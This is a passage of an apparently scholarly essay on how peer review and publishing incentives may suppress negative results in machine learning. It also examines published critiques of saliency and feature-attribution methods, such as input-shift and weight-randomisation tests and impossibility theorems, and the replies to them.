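The most obvious form of suppression is rejection. To detect bias, researchers would need a list of all submissions, with the direction of each paper's result, an independent rating of its soundness, and the decision. They could then compare acceptance rates for negative and positive papers of similar quality. ICLR's public archive contains the submissions and decisions, but someone would have to label the results and rate the papers. For 2026, NeurIPS has labels chosen by authors, but its acceptance rates by type are apparently still unpublished and would need careful interpretation. If Negative Results papers had a low acceptance rate, the cause could be hostile reviewers, the extra requirement that results be surprising, or authors submitting their best critiques as General papers.

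Peer review can also delay a negative result. Authors often resubmit a rejected paper to the next large conference, so two rejections can add most of a year, during which developers go on using the faulty tool. Comparing the time from first preprint to publication for negative and positive papers would test whether negative results are delayed more. ICLR's archive also helps with this comparison, but it may add to the delay, because later reviewers can look up an earlier rejection and hold it against the paper. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of people who had recently taken part in conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, found that researchers favour open reviewing but worry about this resubmission bias.

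The authors may instead publish a milder claim. "This detector does not detect lies" might become "This detector is less accurate on fiction". Successive drafts would show the change, and the reviews between them might show who asked for it. But the milder claim is sometimes the correct one, and a reviewer who makes authors withdraw an exaggeration has done a good job. Anyone comparing the drafts would therefore have to check whether the evidence supported the original wording.

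Some results end up in a workshop or on a blog. Researchers could trace this displacement by searching for the titles and author names in rejected submissions, and by asking people who wrote workshop papers and blog posts where they had first hoped to publish. They would need to ask because some people prefer a blog, which is quick and may reach the engineers who use the tool.

Finally, researchers may never write up or submit a negative result, which leaves no trace in conference records. Measuring this requires a list of projects made before the results were known, such as a funder's grants or a laboratory's experiment logs. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites one such study, by Franco and colleagues, which followed social science experiments funded through the US National Science Foundation and found that about two-thirds of the null results were never written up. No AI laboratory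 appears to have published a comparable count for its own experiments.

Counts of accepted papers cannot distinguish between these routes. Suppose researchers obtain $N$ sound negative results, submit a fraction $w$ of them, and see a fraction $a$ of those accepted. The number of accepted papers is

$$A = N \times w \times a.$$

The number of published negative results does not show whether others were lost, or at what stage. Researchers in one field might obtain 100 negative results, submit 80 and get 20 accepted, while those in another obtain 100, submit only 25 and get 20 accepted. The first field would need to examine its reviewing and the second its researchers' incentives, but both would have 20 published papers. A third field, where researchers obtained only 20 negative results and published them all, would have the same count. Delay and softening are even harder to detect from this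 count, since a late paper counts as much as a prompt one, and a softened critique may be mistaken for a new method with a few caveats.

### How little one rejection shows

Complaints about suppression often begin with a good critical paper that a conference rejected. NeurIPS has twice measured how much such decisions depend on luck. In 2014 the organisers of the experiment, Cortes and Lawrence, gave about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). When the experiment was repeated in 2021, the two committees disagreed on 23 per cent of 882 papers (Beygelzimer and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

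Based on the 2014 figures, a paper rejected by one committee had roughly an 18 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. This is an average over all rejected papers, many of them weak, so a sound paper near the borderline presumably had a much higher chance.

If a fair conference would accept 50 per cent of sound critiques of safety tools and a biased one only 35 per cent, one rejection of a sound critique multiplies the odds of bias by 1.3 (0.65/0.50). That raises a 50 per cent probability of bias to 57 per cent. An investigator would need about 170 critiques and 170 comparable positive papers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in acceptance rates at the 5 per cent significance level.

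The text of a review can be more informative than the decision. If all the reviewers call a paper sound and the area chair rejects it because it offers no fix, the demand for a fix evidently decided that case. It is unclear how common such cases are, and many reviews are less explicit. In *Want Better ML Reviews?*, a position paper for ICML, Zhong (2026) complains of reviewers who attach stock phrases such as "no theory" or "needs more experiments" to every submission, and argues that conferences reject papers that reviewers liked because they have no room for more presentations. These claims draw largely on experience and examples, but they offer plausible alternative explanations for rejections. An author who suspects prejudice against negative results should check whether rejected papers with positive results received the same comments.

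None of this shows that conferences are fair to negative results, because the experiments measured disagreement between committees, and two committees that share a prejudice will agree. If both always rejected papers that report a problem without offering a fix, those papers would make NeurIPS look more consistent.

### What reviewers object to

Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW*, have come closest to counting the relevant complaints. They studied "lazy thinking", or dismissing a paper based on superficial rules of thumb. They started from ACL Rolling Review's list of common but weak criticisms, which includes "The results are negative".

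They used 684 reviews of 476 natural language processing papers from 2022. ACL Rolling Review normally assigns three reviewers to a paper, so many of these papers' reviews must be missing. They had GPT-4 search each review's summary of weaknesses and extract passages that might fit the list. This produced 1,776 segments, most of them a single sentence. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience labelled 500 segments, and a more senior researcher settled disagreements. A smaller language model, trained on human labels, then classified the other 1,276.

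Three annotators checked 100 of the segments GPT-4 had extracted and judged that 74 per cent were real candidates for lazy thinking. Purkayastha and colleagues also report a recall of 100 per cent, but this does not show that GPT-4 found every candidate, because they drew the sample only from segments it had extracted.

They measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

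where $p_o$ is the share of segments on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the original list, the annotators reached only 0.31 on a batch of 50 segments. Fuller descriptions raised this to 0.38 on the same batch, and worked examples brought it to 0.52 on a new one. A fresh group of annotators got 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48, so the improvement was not just a matter of two people getting used to each other. In the first round, the annotators could usually recognise a harmless comment but struggled to say which kind of lazy thinking a bad one showed. Totals for single categories are therefore much less reliable than the total for lazy thinking as a whole.

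The most frequent category was requests for extra experiments without proper justification, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. The category totals appear only in a bar chart without numbers, so the exact ratio of "extra experiment" to "results negative" is not available. Individual batches suggest that the ratio is unstable. In the third-round batch of 50, the final labels include five "results negative" and four "extra experiment". In the first batch, one annotator used "results negative" for only one segment, and the other put that segment in a different category.

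Even an exact count would not measure hostility to papers about failure. The example that Purkayastha and colleagues gave their annotators for "The results are negative" comes from a review of a new method. The reviewer asks why some of the method's scores got worse with more training examples. A reviewer could reasonably ask this and still welcome a paper written to show that a popular method fails.

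The list also has no category for "offers no solution". GPT-4 was looking for passages that matched the list, so it may have skipped a sentence like "the authors propose no remedy". If it did extract it, an annotator might have filed it under "The authors should have done [X] instead". LAZYREVIEW therefore cannot show how common the demand for an alternative is. To find out, researchers could add the category and apply it to reviews of papers that report failures. They would also need to count those papers, because a complaint that appears in 1 per cent of all reviews could still appear in half the reviews of papers that report failures.

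ACL's 2023 conference asked authors about problems with their reviews. Purkayastha and colleagues cite a report by the programme chairs, Rogers and colleagues, that heuristics of this kind made up 24.3 per cent of the problems authors raised. That is a share of reported problems, so it does not show what share of reviews were lazy, and many authors may have had nothing to report. The authors were also judging criticism of their own work. The figure is not broken down by heuristic, so complaints about negative results could account for most of it or almost none.

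### Changing only the result

The cleanest way to test whether reviewers care about the direction of a result is to change only the direction. Emerson and colleagues did this in 2008 and 2009 with reviewers for two orthopaedic journals, in a trial summarised in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) from the European Association of Science Editors. They invented a report of a well-designed clinical trial and wrote two versions with the same methods section and the same deliberate errors. The treatment made a difference in only one version.

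The journals received 210 reviews. Reviewers recommended publication for 97.3 per cent of the positive versions and 80.0 per cent of the versions that reported no difference. They found an average of 0.41 planted errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They also scored the positive version's methods higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although the methods were identical.

The difference in errors found is perhaps the most troubling of the three, because it shows how a bias could look like quality control. Every error the reviewers pointed out was real, so an editor who read only the reviews of the negative version would see accurate, careful criticism and might rightly ask for corrections. The unfairness is visible only in comparison with the positive version, where reviewers let the same errors through. Anyone looking for bias in public conference reviews therefore can't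 rule it out by checking that the objections to a negative paper are correct.

The trial is good evidence that a result can influence reviewers, but it applies only partly to machine learning. Its negative version reported that a treatment made no difference, which resembles a new method failing to beat the old one. A critique of a popular safety tool usually has a definite and sometimes startling finding. Reviewers might like that more than a null result, or scrutinize it even more closely if their own work relied on the tool. The trial's reviewers also recommended publishing most papers of either kind, whereas the large machine learning conferences reject most submissions, so a small penalty for negative results could lead to more rejections there.

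Nobody appears to have run the equivalent trial at a machine learning conference. To test whether reviewers penalise a negative result for offering no alternative, the organisers could prepare two versions of a sound paper about a tool's failure, one with a modest fix and one without. If reviewers gave the version without the fix lower scores for soundness, the missing fix would have biased their judgement, because the evidence for the failure would be the same in both. A lower overall score would be harder to interpret, because the version with a fix does offer more. The organisers would also have to justify using reviewers' scarce time on a paper that nobody meant to publish.

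Reviewers do not make the final decision, and editors may correct for reviewers' preferences. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed manuscripts submitted to the medical journal JAMA between 1996 and 1999. After adjustment for study characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for negative ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.96). The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the editors were neutral. The data are compatible with anything from a slight preference for negative results to nearly doubled odds for positive ones. They make a very large bias at this stage unlikely, at least at JAMA in those years.

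### What is missing from the published literature

In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) used published papers to infer what was missing from research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, such as those of fluid flow. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. When an event does not occur in $n$ independent trials, an approximate 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is $3/n$, so abstracts with only negative results probably made up less than 1.3 per cent of this literature.

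McGreivy and Hakim used a natural experiment to test whether a field could have such a record because its methods really do succeed. One group consisted of 76 articles that claimed to beat standard numerical methods on speed or amount of computation. The other was a random sample of 60 articles about a technique that specialists know to be slower than standard methods for these problems. If authors reported speed regardless of how it turned out, both groups should have mentioned it about equally often. In the first group, 61 abstracts (80 per cent) compared speed with a standard method. In the second, only 5 abstracts did (8 per cent), and only 7 articles made the comparison anywhere in the text.

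Part of the gap may exist because authors in the second group saw no point in repeating what every specialist knew, or cared about something other than speed. Even so, newcomers who read these articles would not learn that the technique is slow. McGreivy and Hakim also found more direct signs of selective reporting in the articles that claimed success. Some gave running times for only certain equations, and some used a strong baseline in the main text but a weaker one in the abstract. The pair say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof.

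Much of this evidence concerns softening and omission inside published papers, which can happen without a reviewer asking for it. Researchers who build safety tools have similar incentives when they test their own inventions, so the finding gives some reason to expect the same omissions in their papers. The count of zero purely negative abstracts applies less well to safety tools. It comes from a literature made up largely of attempts to get machine learning to work on a problem, whereas a good number of papers on safety tools are written to show that a tool fails. McGreivy and Hakim's own article is a critique of that sort. They reran ten published comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard method beat the machine learning one. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article although it offers no better solver, but a single acceptance is weak evidence, just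 as a single rejection would be.

In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan before researchers collect data and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

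*Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier version of the study, explains the sampling. The researchers searched psychology journals for phrases like "test the hypothesis", picked papers at random from the results, and counted a hypothesis as supported even if the support was partial. The ordinary papers came from across the field, while the registered reports came from authors who had chosen an unusual format. Those authors may have been more willing to test doubtful ideas, or to repeat experiments they suspected would fail.

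If the two groups had tested equally plausible hypotheses, the odds of a positive result should have been the same in both. They were 0.96/0.04 = 24 in the ordinary papers and 0.44/0.56 ≈ 0.8 in the registered reports, a ratio of about 30. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible cause of this gap is less publication bias in registered reports, fewer false positives, or both. At JAMA the corresponding ratio for the editors' decisions alone was 1.3. The two ratios come from different disciplines and measure different things, so they can't be compared exactly. But the difference is large enough to suggest that most of the distortion in an ordinary literature arises before an editor decides, when researchers choose what to test, how to analyse it and whether to write it up. Franco and colleagues' finding about unwritten null results is consistent with this.

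If machine learning resembles these fields, reforms aimed only at reviewers would recover a small part of the missing negative results. The resemblance is quite uncertain, because an experiment on a language model may take an afternoon and the researcher can post the result online the same evening. Established safety tools also attract critics who have no stake in the tools' success and may advance their careers by showing that the tools fail. These critics have less reason to abandon a negative result than a psychologist whose own theory has just failed.

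McGreivy and Hakim recommend that machine learning journals and conferences accept registered reports. The format would be particularly useful for safety tools, because reviewers would approve a test of, say, a lie detector before anyone knew whether it passed, and could not later reject the paper for reporting a failure without a fix. But machine learning experiments are often quick and private, so authors could run the test first and register only the plans whose results they liked, and the journal would have trouble noticing.

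### AI reviewers

Language models now write some conference reviews, and they may have biases of their own. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a company that detects machine-written text, that AI wrote 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026. At ICML 2026, according to Zhong, a hidden-watermark check found that about 1 per cent of reviews broke a rule against using language models. The two figures come from different conferences and detection methods, and a watermark catches only reviewers who paste the marked file into a model.

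Several studies have found that AI reviewers are generous. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 ICLR reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 by humans. *Gen-Review* (2025), a large dataset of AI-written reviews, shows the same tendency. With neutral instructions, the model rated papers slightly below the acceptance threshold in only 35 reviews. When the researchers told it to be negative, it recommended rejection, but mostly with a mild 4. With positive instructions, it almost always gave an 8 or a 9.

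This generosity does not by itself bias review against negative results. If an AI reviewer adds a point to every paper and the conference accepts the same number as before, the ranking stays the same. The reviewer would put negative results at a disadvantage if it added a point only to papers that announce an improvement.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this. In a simulation of research and reviewing, AI reviewers overrated papers written by language models and undervalued critical work by human authors. *LLM-REVal* attributes this partly to the models' preferences in writing style and partly to how they respond to critical discussion. However, a paper can discuss risks or limitations critically and still report a positive result, so the simulation did not test how reviewers treat negative results.

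No published experiment appears to have given AI reviewers two versions of a paper that differ only in the direction of the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* argues that models inherit a positive bias from the literature they learn from, and proposes experiments to test this but does not run them. The main one would have models predict the outcomes of completed clinical trials, which would test their optimism about research, not their fairness as reviewers. Unlike the experiment by Emerson and colleagues, a direct test would take up no human reviewers' time. The wording would need careful control, because *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that rewriting a paper's language can change an AI reviewer's verdict even when the research is the same. If the negative version sounded more hesitant, it might get a lower score for that reason.

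### Workshops, blogs and preprints

Negative results that don't appear at the main conferences can be presented or published elsewhere. NeurIPS has hosted the workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better! (ICBINB), which, as Karl and colleagues note, showcases unexpected negative results in machine learning. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP has showcased negative results in language research since 2020, and its papers enter the public archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In 2022, ICLR introduced a track for reviewed blog posts, in which authors can re-examine others' published work. However, Karl and colleagues regret that the *Journal of Interesting Negative Results in Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning* has seen little activity in recent years.

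These outlets publish results that might otherwise go unpublished, but they may also make displacement easier. A main-track reviewer who finds a critique sound but unexciting can feel comfortable recommending a workshop instead. The size of either effect is unknown, because nobody seems to have systematically asked workshop authors whether a conference had rejected their paper first. Many workshops also let authors submit the same work to a conference later, so a workshop paper may be an early draft of a conference paper rather than a substitute for one.

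Preprint servers have been the most dependable way to bypass reviewers, since their moderators check that a paper is suitable without judging its importance. But arXiv, the largest server for machine learning, announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that from October each submitter could post at most two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

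The limit doesn't affect most researchers, who finish fewer than two papers a month. It applies to the person who submits a paper, so a team can spread its papers among its members. This may partly explain why submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit matters more to someone who works alone, or who likes to post short notes as soon as an experiment fails. If that person had two new methods and one failed replication ready in the same month, they would probably hold back the replication. A moderator could also find a brief report that one detector fails on one model thin and narrow, even if the report is correct and several companies use the detector.

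## Attribution methods: the tests they failed and the replies

Critiques of attribution methods are useful case studies because several date from 2017 and 2018, so other researchers have had time to answer them, and some of the original reviews are public. They can help show whether a particular critique was sound and what happened to it afterwards, which statistics on reviewing cannot. The early experiments used image classifiers that are now very outdated, but most of the arguments don't depend on the model.

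### How a gradient saliency map works

An image classifier turns the pixel values $x$ into a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$, such as "junco", a small bird. The simplest saliency method takes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x},$$

which measures how fast the score would change if someone brightened that pixel slightly. Software computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network and usually displays their absolute values as brightness. In a toy model with two pixels and the score $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, the map is $(3, 0.1)$, so the first pixel is bright and the second almost black.

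On real networks these maps tend to look noisy, and researchers have devised variants that look better. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha.$$

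Guided Backprop sets negative derivatives to zero at each stage of the backward pass, which produces crisp outlines. GradCAM uses derivatives at a late layer and produces a coarse blob, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that blob by the Guided Backprop map. Crisp outlines are weaker evidence of what the network was responding to than they appear, because a program with no access to the network can also draw a crisp outline of a bird.

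### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether a map stays the same when the data change in a way that makes no difference to the model. A unit in the first layer of a network computes $w^\top x + b$. Add a constant vector $m$ to every image, and replace the unit's bias $b$ with $b - w^\top m$. Then

$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b,$$

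so everything the network computes from there on is identical. The old and new networks have the same weights, outputs and gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method must therefore give both the same map, a principle they call input invariance.

Gradient × input violates input invariance because shifting the input by $m$ makes the method multiply the gradient by $x + m$ instead of $x$. Suppose images of handwritten digits have a background of 0 and strokes of 1, and someone subtracts 1 from every pixel. For pixels with a derivative of 0.3, the importance falls from 0.3 to 0 in the strokes and from 0 to −0.3 in the background. The same model now seems to rely on the background instead of the strokes.

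Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a small digit classifier with 98.3 per cent accuracy. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed. Gradient × input failed, as did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. When the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, Integrated Gradients passed with a uniform shift, because the baseline shifted with the image, but failed when the researchers added a checkered pattern. They also drew a cat by hand and calculated a shift that made several methods show the cat as the explanation for a digit.

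A defender of Integrated Gradients can reply that its attributions should change when the baseline represents something different. After the shift, zero means white, so a baseline of zeros compares the digit with a white page instead of a black one. On this view, a user who changes the data format should also change the baseline. This is a fair reply to the uniform shift, but it requires users to know how the data was prepared and to choose a baseline deliberately. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data first, but concede that this would not protect against every transformation.

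The paper by Kindermans and his co-authors offers a test and a principle but no new method. PatternAttribution, an existing method that Kindermans and several of them had invented, passed every version of the test.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" appeared as a preprint in November 2017 and was also submitted to ICLR 2018. Kindermans and colleagues presented it at a NIPS workshop that December, before ICLR announced its decisions, and Springer published it as a book chapter in 2019. Later papers cite the preprint, the workshop or the chapter, which suggests that ICLR did not publish it. ICLR 2018 did publish the paper that introduced PatternAttribution, by largely the same people. This is weak evidence that the conference preferred new methods to critiques, because the two papers may have differed in quality and chance plays a large part in single decisions. Other papers on saliency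 maps were citing the critique by 2018.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues changed the model instead of the data. Their weight randomisation test is now the standard example of a sanity check.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether attribution maps change when a network's learned weights are randomised. The researchers drew maps for a photograph using Inception v3, an object-recognition network, then replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and drew the maps again. They continued block by block towards the input until no learned weights remained after 17 rounds. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They compared the maps using rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and measures of visual similarity.

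The label randomisation test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared a method's maps for a network trained on the true labels with its maps for a network trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. The second network memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a method produced the same maps of CT scans for a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

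Plain gradients and GradCAM passed these tests, but Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on the measure. The outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised. The rank correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high, but with the signs included, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

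Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to edge detection, a technique that finds sharp transitions in an image without using a model. An edge detector's output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. When gradient × input is applied to handwritten digits, the digit shows up even if the gradient is pure noise, because the background pixels are zero and so is their product with any gradient.

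Some related methods pass only non-negative weights backwards, and their failure has a mathematical explanation. The product of a long chain of non-negative matrices tends towards a matrix of the form $C = c\gamma^\top$. For any vector $v$ arriving from the upper layers,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^\top v),$$

which is always a multiple of the same vector $c$. The upper layers can then change only the scale of the map, which disappears when the software normalises it, or its sign.

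The paper by Adebayo and colleagues, like the one that introduced the shift test, offered no new saliency method. They described their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

NIPS (now NeurIPS) accepted the paper and published its three reviews. No reviewer asked for a new saliency method. The most favourable reviewer wanted a summary of which existing methods the authors would recommend, and thought that leaving it out reduced the paper's potential impact. This reviewer raised the score to 8 after the authors' response, which included more methods. Another rated the paper marginally below acceptance because it barely discussed its results and lacked easily obtained measurements. The third gave it a 7 but noted that the tests could identify bad explanations but not good ones, and would not have argued very strongly against rejection.

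So a critique without a fix could get into the main conference in 2018. But the paper also gave other researchers two tests to reuse, so it is weaker evidence about critiques that only report a failure.

The reviewer who gave a 7 also suspected a technical error. The reviewer thought the paper described Guided Backprop incorrectly, and the Guided GradCAM maps seemed pixel-for-pixel identical to the Guided Backprop maps. The reviewer asked, "Was the implementation correct?" and also asked what would happen if the layers were randomised from the input end. Adebayo and colleagues later posted a correction alongside their code. They had reported that Guided Backprop was completely invariant to the model's weights, but the correction says that randomising the lower layers does distort its map. They added that the map from a fully randomised network still looks very much like the input, and that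 the paper's overall findings stand. They did not give the cause of the error.

The claim that Guided Backprop is completely invariant to a model's weights was too strong, as a tiny network shows. If the score is $2\max(0, x_2) - \max(0, x_1)$ and both inputs are positive, the gradient is $(-1, 2)$. Guided Backprop removes the negative entry, leaving $(0, 2)$. Swapping the two weights changes the map to $(2, 0)$. Yet the version in the conference proceedings still reports "no change regardless of model degradation" for Guided Backprop. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still lists it among methods independent of a model's parameters.

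### Replies to the randomisation tests

The earliest dispute was about the signs of attribution scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, repeated the randomization test with signed scores and their method passed. That agrees with the signed correlations that Adebayo and colleagues reported. The result supports the method's signed scores but not displays that omit the signs, and many users see only the display.

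*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified responds to weight randomisation. This finding does not cover Guided Backprop, which modifies gradients.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. The digit is the only object in a picture of a handwritten digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. The correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit, so the two maps can look alike even if the saliency method works perfectly. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both the trained model and the images used for the comparison.

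They therefore averaged the difference between the trained and random maps over several tasks $t$ that the image $x$ could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big) \Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ a random model. They also designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and a network had to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they placed photographs of two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and highlighted the relevant object.

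This refutes the claim that Guided Backprop always ignores the model, but it does not show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs. $\Lambda$ can be well above zero if the map changes on one artificial task and hardly at all on the natural one, which is the task most users care about. The evidence also consists mainly of example images. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the tests, when performed carefully, may be too easy to pass to reveal much about which method is better.

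Binder and colleagues found a fault in the measurement. One of the similarity measures, SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of matching patches in two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both variances are 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.0009, the factor is 1 for identical patches and about 0.009 for unrelated ones. A method that outputs random noise produces unrelated maps every time, so it gets an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

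Randomising the top layers also changes the model less than one might expect. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot either, so a correct map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations from the lower layers also tend to dominate the layers above, even when the weights there are random. According to a theorem by Binder and colleagues, if one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size, and the stronger group's total contribution to a unit is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to that unit. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When the researchers randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs still correlated strongly with the original ones.

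Binder and his co-authors then ranked the methods by occlusion, replacing each map's top-ranked regions with blurred copies. On 1,000 images, Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Binder and several of the co-authors had invented. They concede that occlusion also has problems, because it tests the model on unnatural images.

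Binder and colleagues do not dispute that an explanation should depend on the model. They accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights affect the attribution map, but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. They suggest refinements, but admit that these are hard to define formally or would have to be adapted to each network. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, published the paper in 2023, so a critique of a test could be accepted there without a finished replacement.

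By then, the original tests had already prompted a fix. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input and LRP so that their maps changed much more when the researchers randomised the network. For a network trained on random labels, the old map still showed the outline of a 3, but the new one did not. Passing the tests is not enough to show that the new maps are better explanations, because noise can pass too. The NIPS reviewer who gave a 7 had predicted that optimising for the tests "would not get the community a lot farther".

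### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit for a class of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and the popular method SHAP.

Let $\Phi(f, x)$ be the list of scores that a method gives the features of input $x$ under model $f$. The method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output,

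$$\sum_i \Phi_i(f, x) = f(x) - f(\bar{x}),$$

where SHAP uses an average output in place of $f(\bar{x})$. It is linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. Now suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would lower the output ($H_0$) or raise it ($H_1$). The user follows some rule $h$, which takes the scores and gives the probability of answering "raise". For any complete and linear method, and any moderately rich class of models, the theorem implies that

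$$\inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f, x)) + \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f, x))\big] \le 1.$$

The two terms are the user's guaranteed accuracies when the right answer is "raise" and when it is "lower". Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total. Neural networks are easily a rich enough class.

Two lending models whose only input is the applicant's savings, $x$, show how this happens. The baseline is 0 and the applicant has 1 unit. Model A gives a credit score of $x$. Model B gives $4x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $3 - 2x$ after that. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so by completeness the method must attribute 1 to savings in both cases. But saving slightly more would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. A rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for both models.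 Linearity helps extend this argument to models with many inputs.

The applicant could find out by running the model again with savings of 1.01, which gives 1.01 under A and 0.98 under B. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach more generally, saying that once users have defined their question, simply evaluating the model several times can work better than many complicated attribution methods. Their paper offers a theorem and this alternative, which takes little compute, but no new attribution method.

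The theorem is about guarantees. It does not show that trained networks often come in such pairs, so a method may do much better than chance on the models people use. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. In the example, the gradients would be 1 and −2, and the applicant would get the right answer.

Bilodeau and colleagues posted the preprint in December 2022 and revised it in April 2023. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a general science journal, published it in 2024. A wait of about a year is normal for a journal. It is unclear from this record whether a conference had rejected the paper before, since NeurIPS keeps most of its rejections private.

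Other desirable properties also conflict. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. It found an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog that drastically altered the saliency map but moved the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307. It also raised the question of whether an explanation should be stable if the model itself is not. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that such stability conflicts with recourse, meaning advice on how to change a decision. Suppose a lender accepts applicants who ask for a very small or a very large loan, and rejects those in between. A useful score would be negative near the lower limit, where applicants should ask for less, and positive near the upper limit, where they should ask for more.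 If the score changes smoothly, it must pass through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no advice.

### Influence functions

Another kind of attribution traces a model's output to the training examples behind it. A safety researcher might want to know which documents led a language model to deceive. The direct method is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the results, but repeating this for millions of documents would take far too much computation.

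Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of that average loss. Removing example $z$ changes the parameters by approximately

$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

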